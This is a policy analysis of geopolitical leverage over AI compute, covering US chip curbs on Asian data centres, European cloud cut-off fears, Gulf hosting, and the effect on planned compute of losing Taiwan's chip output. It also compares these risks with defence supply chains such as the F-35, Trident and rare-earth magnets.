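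Existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, but lenders reacted within days. Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, that faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders (Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). The largest is a $6.6 billion loan sought by Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance and others. Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to that loan (Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*), and breaching those terms could let the lenders declare a default.

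The caution affected other projects too. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the Indonesian company Zankore had not yet drawn on a loan of up to $3.1 billion. Lenders were asking whether its chips could legally enter the country, and whether another company needed a licence for a South Korean site meant for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reported that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, had paused its plans to list in the United States.

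Asia-Pacific borrowing for data centres still reached $36.9 billion by 2 December, up 45% on 2025, and Faisal found no report of a cancelled deal. But analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected operators and lenders to stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule. A planner estimating how quickly a cut-off would take effect should therefore count from when lenders start to worry, which may be long before the cut-off affects any chips.

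In early December, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives (AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026)). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). The new rule is only one cause of this shift. ByteDance was already giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget in May, partly because Beijing wanted it to (Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).

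Chinese companies would probably need years to replace the foreign capacity in full. The main constraint is chips, because Huawei makes so few. Buildings and power won't hold the companies back for long. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely completes 100-megawatt data centres in under a year. ByteDance was discussing another five to six gigawatts in Inner Mongolia in September, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

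Washington would lose much less. Nvidia would lose sales, but much of the remaining cost would fall on Malaysian landlords, Asian banks and companies such as Nscale. By the four-question test, the United States has a great deal of leverage here.

So far, however, the United States has mostly used that leverage to deny access rather than to bargain. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), but coercion normally comes with a demand. BIS has not named anything ByteDance could do to regain unrestricted access. That could change if President Trump offers easier licensing in a trade deal. The companies might escape pressure by making a concession, but if they are denied access, their only option is to replace what they have lost.

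### European fears of an American switch-off

Synergy Research, a market analysis firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of Europe's cloud market. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a US president who declares a national emergency to forbid American companies from dealing with named foreign people or organisations.

In February 2025 Trump used that law against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

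Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout, but it did not say who decided to disconnect him. The two accounts are compatible, because Khan could lose his email while the rest of the court kept its service. The case shows that American sanctions can reach an individual user in Europe, but not that Washington can or would switch off a whole institution. That October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

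In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later Nayara lost access to its Microsoft email and Teams accounts. It sued Microsoft in Delhi, arguing that the company had acted on its own reading of European law and that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the service about a week after cutting it off.

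Nayara, an Indian company, lost an American service because of EU sanctions. Europeans who see only the United States as a threat overlook that European law can also lead a supplier to cut off service. A state that relies on a foreign supplier therefore has to consider every government the supplier might obey.

Both cases involved email, which is comparatively easy to replace. Nayara moved to an Indian provider within days. A ministry that lost access to the American cloud running its AI agents would need new chips, possibly a different model, and time to test whether the new system gave reliable answers.

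European governments had more reason to worry in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. He did not mention cloud services and withdrew the threat within days, but he showed that he would use economic pressure against allies in a territorial dispute. That month France said it would replace Teams and Zoom across its government with a French tool, Visio, by 2027. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to put the most sensitive work under European control.

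In 2025, Microsoft promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland and to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the company. These measures could give Europeans valuable time during a dispute, but they don't remove Washington's authority over the American parent companies. European-owned data centres avoid that problem but still depend on Nvidia's chips.

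### Leverage in both directions in the Gulf

The table applies the four questions in both directions to the planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

| Question | Abu Dhabi against American tenants | Washington against Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the service? | Yes, by cutting the power or closing the site | Partly: it can stop new chips, updates and American staff, but not chips already running |
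| How fast? | Within hours | Days for support, years for the chips to wear out |
| What would it lose? | Rent, future chips and perhaps American military protection | Gulf investment, a site for its companies and some influence |
| How long would replacement take? | Days for inference with reserved chips elsewhere, years for several gigawatts | Years for chips of similar quality and number |

The Emirati government's leverage is small today. Everlyn and colleagues put total American data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, so the campus's first 200 megawatts equal less than 0.4% of that, and the full five gigawatts would equal about 9%. These shares would be a poor guide to the government's leverage if a developer had its main training run there, because a threat in the final weeks could delay a new model even if the developer had a recent checkpoint at home.

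A host can apply pressure without making an open threat. It can delay a grid connection, reject engineers' visas or order a long safety inspection, and Washington would struggle to prove that any of these was political. It can also hold back money. If Washington eased its chip rules in July 2026 partly to revive Emirati investments, as Just Security inferred, the UAE gained from its financial leverage before the campus had opened.

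Washington's leverage over the site works more slowly but lasts longer. If the UAE seized the campus, its engineers would have to run it without Nvidia's security fixes and with fewer working chips each year. The UAE also relies on American forces for protection, which gives Washington leverage outside computing.

CSIS describes the relationship as "asymmetric interdependence" and notes that the Gulf states still hedge between the United States and China. China's chips are less advanced, but CSIS argues that Beijing doesn't tightly regulate their export and that China leads in open-source models. Chinese chips now look like a weaker alternative, given Huawei's low output and the export controls that China proposed in October. Chinese models are a more realistic option because the UAE could run them on American chips it already has.

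### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A domestic supplier can also refuse a government's terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, but allowed up to six months to phase Claude out.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

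Anthropic worried about what the Pentagon would do with its models, and the Pentagon worried that Anthropic could change or withhold them. Moving the data centres to the United States would not have settled either concern. But the dispute went to courts whose rulings bind both parties, an option a government may not have against a foreign host.

### Does mutual dependence restrain both sides?

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue that interdependence usually makes coercion less effective, because each side can hurt the other. They expected global networks to have several hubs and to become more balanced as newcomers filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that important networks have become more lopsided, and that users find it hard to leave a hub until many others leave too.

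The evidence from AI compute so far favours Farrell and Newman. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. But Farrell and Newman accept that networks can change in the longer term. Each American restriction on access gives Tencent and ByteDance another reason to buy Chinese chips, which may reduce American leverage in the 2030s.

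Mutual dependence has delayed some restrictions. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back export restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. China has often used its control over rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need, as pressure. Its commerce ministry also threatened unspecified countermeasures against the remote-access rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Yet Washington issued the rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

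Europe also has a chokepoint, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A European government could threaten to stop their export or maintenance, but a stoppage would hurt TSMC and soon the European companies that need its chips. Taiwan similarly hopes that its fabs protect it, an idea often called its "silicon shield".

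Restraint also requires that the people who make the decision feel the losses it causes. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricts a chip sale, the lost revenue is Nvidia's, not the bureau's. A president who cares more about winning a dispute than about cloud companies' profits may accept losses that would deter the companies themselves.

Small customers are the least protected from this kind of pressure. Switching off all of Europe's American cloud services would cost the United States enormous revenue and probably drive customers away for good, so the threat is hard to believe. Cutting off one prosecutor or one refinery does it almost no harm. A ministry should therefore apply the four questions to its own contracts, because what protects its country's economy may not protect a single public body.

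## Estimating the effect of losing Taiwan's chip output

An earthquake or a war could halt production at Taiwan's chip factories even if no one intended to put pressure on their customers, and contracts could not restore it. The damage to AI would depend on how much of the chip supply comes from Taiwan, how long it stops, and how many chips data centres had planned to add in that time.

### Taiwan's share of each step

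About 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI needs, come from Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Another common figure is that Taiwan produces 92% of logic chips below 10 nanometres. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* takes this figure from the US International Trade Commission, which gives Taiwan 21% of the world's total chipmaking capacity.

The 92% figure comes from an industry report that used data from 2019. In 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69% of that capacity in 2022 and South Korea had most of the rest. But these figures include processors for phones and PCs, some of which Samsung makes. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, so 90% is still a reasonable working figure for Taiwan's share of those.

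Advanced packaging is probably even more concentrated, though there is no equally good count. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported in July that every Blackwell chip made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC is adding more packaging capacity in Taiwan, where Chiayi county, in the south, is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

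The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had roughly 80% of the high-bandwidth memory market in 2025, by Counterpoint Research's estimates, and Micron had nearly all the rest. A crisis in Taiwan could still disrupt the supply of this memory, because SK Hynix buys the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks from TSMC and Micron does much of its high-bandwidth memory work in Taiwan.

A finished AI chip needs all three steps, so the step with the least remaining capacity limits the supply. If 10% of the processors but only 2% of the packaging came from outside Taiwan, losing Taiwan's output would reduce the world's supply of finished chips to 2% of the usual number.

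### How long an interruption might last

TSMC has recovered quickly from recent earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck eastern Taiwan in April 2024, the company had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. An earthquake in 1999 that killed about 2,400 people cut power to the main chipmaking district for days, and the fabs took weeks to recover fully. A planner could assume a few weeks of lost output, or months if a strong earthquake struck directly beneath the newest fabs.

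A Chinese blockade could stop chip production without damaging any fabs, because Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Natural gas generates over 40% of its electricity, and the island stores only enough gas for about 11 days. The stoppage would last longer than the blockade, because a wafer spends three months or more in a leading-edge fab. If a power failure ruined the unfinished wafers, a two-month blockade could mean five months without new chips.

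If Taiwan's chip factories were bombed, recovery would take years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate looks too short, because TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new factory alone takes two to three years to build (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). Wei also said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high output (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). Rebuilding an existing process would be faster if the engineers survived and were free to work elsewhere.

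A government can impose political restrictions on chip exports overnight and lift them just as fast. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, then suspended them within days. Fabs keep running during such a dispute, so other customers might get more chips.

Governments and wars can also interrupt the supply of materials to the fabs. China's exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. Fabs also need helium, and the war with Iran halted production in Qatar, which supplies 34% of the world's helium. A single war in the Gulf could therefore disrupt both the data centres a country uses there and its supply of chips from Taiwan.

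The essay on Taiwan war timelines also reports odds from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Bettors gave a 22% chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The writer, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% might be a bit high. These odds probably leave out blockades, so they don't measure the full risk to chip supplies.

### Published estimates of economic loss

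The best-known estimates cover whole economies rather than AI, and they differ widely because they describe different events.

| Estimate | Event | Loss | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk | Leaves out sanctions and any military response |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About 5% of world output in the first year | Cuts Taiwan off from world trade |
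| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output | China invades and the United States joins a local conflict |

Bloomberg's estimates include disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling financial markets as well as lost chip supply, so a planner can't use them as the cost of losing TSMC alone. Rhodium's figure measures economic activity at risk, which isn't the same as a fall in output.

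The effect on chip prices is a narrower measure. Liu cites estimates that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise American logic-chip prices by more than 50%. That figure is an average over many kinds of logic chip, including older ones that other countries make. Prices for AI chips would probably rise much more, since buyers would have almost no other suppliers.

All these estimates also predate most of the growth in AI spending. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, provided 41% of TSMC's revenue in 2022. By the third quarter of 2026 it provided 68% of a much larger total, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of TSMC's October earnings call.

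### What a stoppage would do to AI compute

Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a stoppage would slow the growth of AI compute long before it reduced the total. Suppose the installed stock is *S* and normally grows by a factor *g* each year. Over *t* years, data centres would add *S*(*g*ᵗ − 1). If a fraction *f* of that new supply is lost, the stock at the end is:

*S*[1 + (1 − *f*)(*g*ᵗ − 1)] instead of *S* × *g*ᵗ

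If the stock of compute was expected to grow 2.5-fold in a year, losing 90% of that year's new chips would leave it at 1 + 0.1 × 1.5, or 1.15 times its starting size. The world would then have 46% of the compute it expected.

Recent growth has been faster. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table shows how much of the planned compute would exist at the end of a stoppage that cut new supply by 90%.

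| Length of stoppage | If compute was growing 2.5-fold a year | If compute was growing 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 97% | 96% |
| Three months | 82% | 77% |
| Six months | 67% | 60% |
| One year | 46% | 37% |
| Two years | 24% | 18% |

Faster planned growth makes the shortfall larger, because more of the compute that people expected to use does not exist yet. The two-year row is the least reliable, since shortages of power or money might have slowed growth anyway.

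These percentages can sound worse than the delay they represent. After a one-year stoppage, the stock of AI compute would be at the level originally planned for about two months into the stoppage, or roughly ten months behind schedule. The delay would stay at about ten months if the fabs were intact and growth resumed at the old rate, but it would keep growing if the fabs had been destroyed.

Chip failures make little difference in the first year. Let *d* be the share of the installed stock that fails annually. Normal supply has to replace those chips as well as add new ones, so after one year the stock is *S*[1 − *d* + (1 − *f*)(*g* − 1 + *d*)]. At 2.5-fold growth, a 5% failure rate lowers the stock from 46% of plan to 44%. The 0.45% replacement rate found in the study of 1,056 Nvidia chips would barely change the 46% figure. If 20% of chips failed, the stock would shrink to 97% of its starting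 size, or 39% of plan. Owners would probably repair chips and run old ones for longer.

The formula leaves out stockpiles and chips already on their way to data centres, either of which would delay the shortage by weeks or months. It also treats all compute as one pool, but in a real shortage the companies and governments that already owned chips would keep them, while a ministry that planned to rent more next year might find none available.

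The United States might keep much of its lead over China. The essay on Taiwan war timelines argues that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and that Washington would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down harder on smuggling. American buyers would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel. But Chinese fabs might survive the war undamaged and keep expanding, so the result depends on which country's domestic production grows faster. The essay describes these points as mostly speculation and calls for proper modelling, which would need better packaging figures than any yet published.

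### What Arizona makes today

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips with the company's 4-nanometre process since late 2024, with yields (the share of usable chips) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the fab supplies Apple with that number. In July it produced some of the first American-made chips for Nvidia's GB300, a current AI product. Those chips still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026).

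The rest of the site is at various stages of construction. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) gives dates for equipment in the next fabs, and TSMC updated part of the schedule in October.

| Arizona plant | Planned process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | In production |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Installing equipment, with production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
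| Fab 3 | 2 nm or better | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fab 4 | 2 nm or better | Early construction |
| Fab 5 | A14, the generation after 2 nm, is planned for its campus | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

The packaging plant matters more to AI than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. If Arizona made 10% of the world's AI processors but only Taiwan could package them, a one-year stoppage in Taiwan would leave the world with 40% of the compute planned for the end of that year, assuming planned growth of 2.5-fold. If Arizona could package them too, the figure would be 46%.

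TSMC started early work on the plant in April, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The American company Amkor may be ready sooner. In 2025 it said its own Arizona plant would begin production in early 2028. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging in the state, according to Joseph Chen's *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (2026). Until one of these plants opens, Arizona's output of AI processors gives the United States little protection against a crisis in Taiwan. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses a different method, so Nvidia would have to adapt and test its chips before switching.

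### The trade deal and Taiwan's limits

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement meant to bring more of the supply chain to America. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The US government often adds another $250 billion, which the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls "additional Taiwan investment". The Stimson Center describes the second sum as credit from Taiwan's government to the companies, so adding the two would count some projects twice. Taiwanese companies can avoid US chip tariffs only if they invest enough in American production.

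TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July, for a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities. At the December ceremony, President Trump gave the total as $365 billion, but the company confirmed it was still $265 billion, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026). The City of Phoenix describes the four plants added in July as fabs, but TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that the number included packaging plants.

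The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term in January 2029. That target looks out of reach for AI chips because only one Arizona fab is running, the next starts in late 2027, and construction will continue beyond 2030. Taiwanese officials called a related demand, to move 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States, "impossible".

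Taiwan also restricts which processes TSMC may take abroad. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which foreign plants must stay two generations behind the company's best technology in Taiwan. According to Liu, senior science officials also want research on new processes to remain in Taiwan. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before Arizona is due to start. Arizona can therefore make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a 4-nanometre process, but not yet the newer Vera Rubin chips, which need 3 nanometres.

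If a war cut Arizona off from the engineers in Taiwan, its fabs could probably keep making existing designs for as long as they had materials and spare parts. Moving to new processes would be much harder.

The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once all the announced fabs are finished. If the same share of AI chips could then be made and packaged outside Taiwan, a one-year stoppage there would leave 58% of planned compute with 2.5-fold annual growth, or 51% with 3.3-fold growth. That improvement is at least several years away. Meanwhile, TSMC is planning 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad.

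### Whether Samsung or Intel could fill the gap

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies outside China with fabs nearly as advanced as TSMC's. Intel began volume production with its 18A process in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own processors. Samsung won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla in July 2025 for chips from its new fab in Taylor, Texas. Neither has yet shown that it can make and package Nvidia's main AI chips in quantities close to TSMC's.

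According to Stratechery, customers stay with TSMC because getting a chip working on another company's process takes years and may end in a worse chip or a failed launch. Most designers won't take that risk to insure themselves against a war that may never happen. Stratechery argues that shortages are more likely to change their minds, because TSMC's caution about building new fabs has already cost its customers sales.

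TSMC has since become less cautious. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion, up from $52–56 billion at the start of the year. This should ease the shortage, but it also gives customers less reason to support a competitor. TSMC is even discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs it. More fabs in Texas would protect supply against an earthquake in Taiwan, but not against a fault or a bad decision within TSMC.

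A customer that wants a second supplier has to prepare before a crisis. It would need a version of its chip that already works on Samsung's or Intel's process, and production capacity reserved with that company. During a stoppage, Apple, carmakers and defence companies would all compete for the same few factories.

### Would the chips protect Taiwan?

People who believe in Taiwan's "silicon shield" think a stoppage caused by war is unlikely because too many countries would suffer from it. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term in his book *Silicon Shield*, which argued that Taiwan's role in electronics gave the United States and other rich countries strong reasons to prevent an attack. Others add that the damage to its own economy would deter China. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, calls a conflict over Taiwan "untenable, even for China".

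The economic damage to China would be large, but governments sometimes accept such losses. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite the risk of severe sanctions, and China's leaders treat unification with Taiwan as a national goal. Decades without an attack are also weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters China, because China had not invaded in the decades before TSMC existed either.

American export controls may weaken the deterrent further, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if the fabs stop. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. It therefore recommends letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and order their own from TSMC, so that China has a reason to leave the fabs alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called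 selling such chips to China "a big mistake" for national security. Stratechery's policy would weaken one reason for an attack, but it would also give China more of the compute that American controls are meant to deny it.

China would have trouble capturing the industry intact. The fabs need Dutch machines, foreign materials and thousands of skilled staff, many of whom might refuse to work for an occupier. This makes seizing the fabs a poor reason to invade, but it doesn't protect them from an invasion launched for other reasons. China could also use a blockade to bargain for access to Taiwan's chips without fighting a full war.

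Whether the United States would send forces to defend Taiwan because of its chips is just as uncertain. Liu treats the shield as a changing mix of strengths and weaknesses, not a stable guarantee, because economic ties don't automatically produce military commitments. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable* warns that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking can lead Washington to impose tariffs and demand concessions as well as offer support.

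Taiwanese critics fear that each fab in Arizona gives the United States one less reason to defend the island. The Stimson Center argues that closer business ties could give it more reason to, though it also reports that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust. The critics' fear is probably premature, because the United States cannot replace Taiwan's packaging or most of its output in the next few years. It becomes more serious in the 2030s, when the Arizona fabs may be able to supply the American armed forces, even if not the whole market.

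## Comparing compute with defence supply chains

Armed forces have relied on foreign suppliers and foreign territory for decades, even for nuclear weapons. Their experience shows which kinds of dependence governments have accepted and what happened when partners fell out. It is a less reliable guide to AI, because some of the usual safeguards are weaker for chips and model weights than for missiles.

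### The F-35's partners and parts

The F-35 is an American fighter jet that allies help to build. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) lists seven partner countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. British companies make about 15% of each jet by value.

Turkey used to be a partner in the F-35 programme too. It planned to buy 100 jets, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian S-400 air defence system, which Washington feared could collect data on the F-35. Within a week, the United States expelled Turkey from the programme. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion, but the jets built for it stayed in America. The Pentagon expected to replace the Turkish suppliers by March 2020, at a cost of $500–600 million, but it was still accepting Turkish parts in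 2022.

Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme even though it made parts that the United States needed. Similarly, hosting data centres or chip factories may not guarantee a country access to American AI. Replacing the Turkish suppliers also took the Pentagon about two years longer than planned, even though they kept delivering parts in the meantime.

The remaining partners have their own worries. In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, some European politicians asked whether the F-35 had a hidden kill switch. The Pentagon said it did not. Even without one, Washington could gradually ground a foreign fleet by withholding spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jets' sensors recognise enemy radars. Israel negotiated the right to add its own electronics and do heavy maintenance at home. A buyer has to get such rights before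 it signs, while the seller still wants the order.

The United States also depends on foreign suppliers for the F-35. In 2022 Lockheed Martin, which builds the jet, told the Pentagon that one component contained a magnet made with a Chinese alloy, which American law prohibits. The Pentagon stopped accepting new jets that September and resumed in October under a waiver. GAO dates two magnet cases to 2023 and 2024, though one of its notes puts the first disclosure in 2022. A defence official told GAO of six-month production stoppages. The Pentagon, which might never have learned about the magnets without Lockheed's disclosure, concluded that they posed no safety risk and issued waivers for both cases.

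### Britain's Trident missiles

Britain's nuclear weapons depend on a single foreign supplier. Under a 1963 agreement, extended to Trident in 1982, Britain bought the right to 58 missiles from a pool that it shares with the US Navy. British submarines collect the missiles from a base in Georgia and return them there for maintenance. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads, though the warheads include some American components.

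The British prime minister can order a launch without American permission or codes, but Britain does not control the long-term supply of its missiles. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British group, judged that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the nuclear force would probably last months rather than years.

Washington has never done so, but it has cancelled a weapon that Britain was counting on. In 1960 Britain gave up its own missile to buy Skybolt, an American air-launched missile. The Kennedy administration dropped Skybolt in 1962, after it had performed badly in tests, and the row that followed led to the agreement on the shared pool. A friendly supplier can cause a crisis through an ordinary budget decision, much as a cloud company might by retiring a chip or model that a foreign ministry still uses.

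A country that runs American-designed chips on its own soil is in a similar position to Britain with Trident. After a cut-off, the chips would probably remain usable for longer than the Trident force, because the chips don't have to return to the maker for maintenance.

### China's rare-earth controls

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into strong magnets for missiles, jets and electric motors. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for the magnets that contain them. In October it announced wider rules that would have refused licences for foreign military use. It suspended some of its controls after a deal with Washington, but Bloomberg reports that the suspension is due to end in January 2027.

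A 2018 US law bans the Pentagon from acquiring certain magnets and metals from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, even inside a subcontractor's part. According to *Executive Order Tightens Covered Materials Waivers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the ban has so far applied to material melted or produced in those countries. From 1 January 2027 it will also cover material mined, refined or separated there, and gallium and germanium will be added to the list that December.

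American producers cannot yet fill the gap. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as U.S. industry struggles* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the United States used about 48,000 tonnes of the most common type of rare-earth magnet in 2025 and made 300 tonnes, or 0.6% of that amount. Capacity should reach 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2026. These figures include magnets for cars and computers, and arms makers use only a small share of the total. But a missile maker has to test each new source before it can use magnets meant for cars. The shortfall is worse for tungsten and tantalum, which American firms last produced in 2015 and 1959 respectively.

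Washington has therefore routinely waived its own ban. In July 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to be stricter, requiring contractors to prove they looked for alternatives and present a plan to drop the prohibited supplier (Renshaw, 2026, *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules*). Less than a month before the deadline, Pentagon officials told major contractors that they would still grant waivers in urgent cases. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines for the war with Iran using only domestic and allied material. Bloomberg reported that shares in two American rare-earth companies fell by as much as 9% and 10% on the news.

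The fall shows a problem with waivers. Companies build mines and magnet plants if they expect the ban to create demand, and each waiver weakens that expectation. But without waivers, the armed forces would run short of weapons during a war.

### American bases and bombs on allied soil

Outside experts estimate that the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The 1951 NATO agreement on visiting forces sets out which country may prosecute a soldier for which offences. Separate agreements, many of them secret, cover the bombs. American personnel hold the bombs and the codes that unlock them, while host countries supply the bases, outer security and, in most cases, the aircraft and pilots that would deliver them. A host needs American release to use a bomb, but Washington cannot order the host's pilots to fly.

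This arrangement has kept the weapons secure for decades, but it does not give the United States control of what happens around them. After a coup attempt in July 2016, Turkey cut the mains power to Incirlik, the base thought to hold the American bombs there. The Americans ran the base on generators for about a week until the power was restored. Turkey also arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters.

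Hosts can also refuse particular operations. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. In January 2026, a month before the war with Iran, the UAE announced that it would not allow attacks on Iran from its land, airspace or waters. The UAE could likewise forbid a tenant to run targeting software in an Abu Dhabi data centre during a war the UAE wanted to stay out of. A contract for a foreign data centre should specify whether the host may forbid particular uses, because a general promise of uninterrupted service might not cover such a ban.

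### How little the Pentagon knows about its suppliers

More than 200,000 suppliers help produce what the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon's main procurement database records one country of origin per contract and leaves out subcontractors. GAO found that closer checks gave very different results.

| Product | First look | Closer look |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 | 114 of 115 contracts recorded as American | Chinese magnets in the jets, and Chinese-made robot arms on the assembly line |
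| Microchips | Nearly all of $1.3 billion in purchases recorded as American | An estimated 88% of microelectronics production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing takes place abroad |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone | Upper tiers of suppliers mainly American, some European | Chinese involvement among lower-tier suppliers |

The microchip row compares slightly different things, because the overseas percentages cover all microelectronics and the Pentagon buys some chips from accredited American makers. The robot arms came from a German manufacturer that a Chinese company later bought, and Lockheed disconnected them from the internet. The case shows why buyers should check a supplier's ownership again after signing a contract.

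The Pentagon has tried to trace suppliers further down its supply chains. After five years of work on the F-35, it knew the origin of the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the jet's 40,000 parts, but officials estimated that they had this information for less than 10% of all the suppliers behind those parts. When another agency surveyed 63 suppliers, 22 declined or did not reply, and only five gave complete answers. In an Air Force test, supply-chain maps produced by commercial software were only 60–70% accurate.

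Suppliers are reluctant to answer because the information is commercially valuable and their contracts don't require them to share it. They also know that reporting a Chinese part could stop production and payment. The Army knows much more about its ammunition, largely because the Pentagon develops the designs and owns the data rights.

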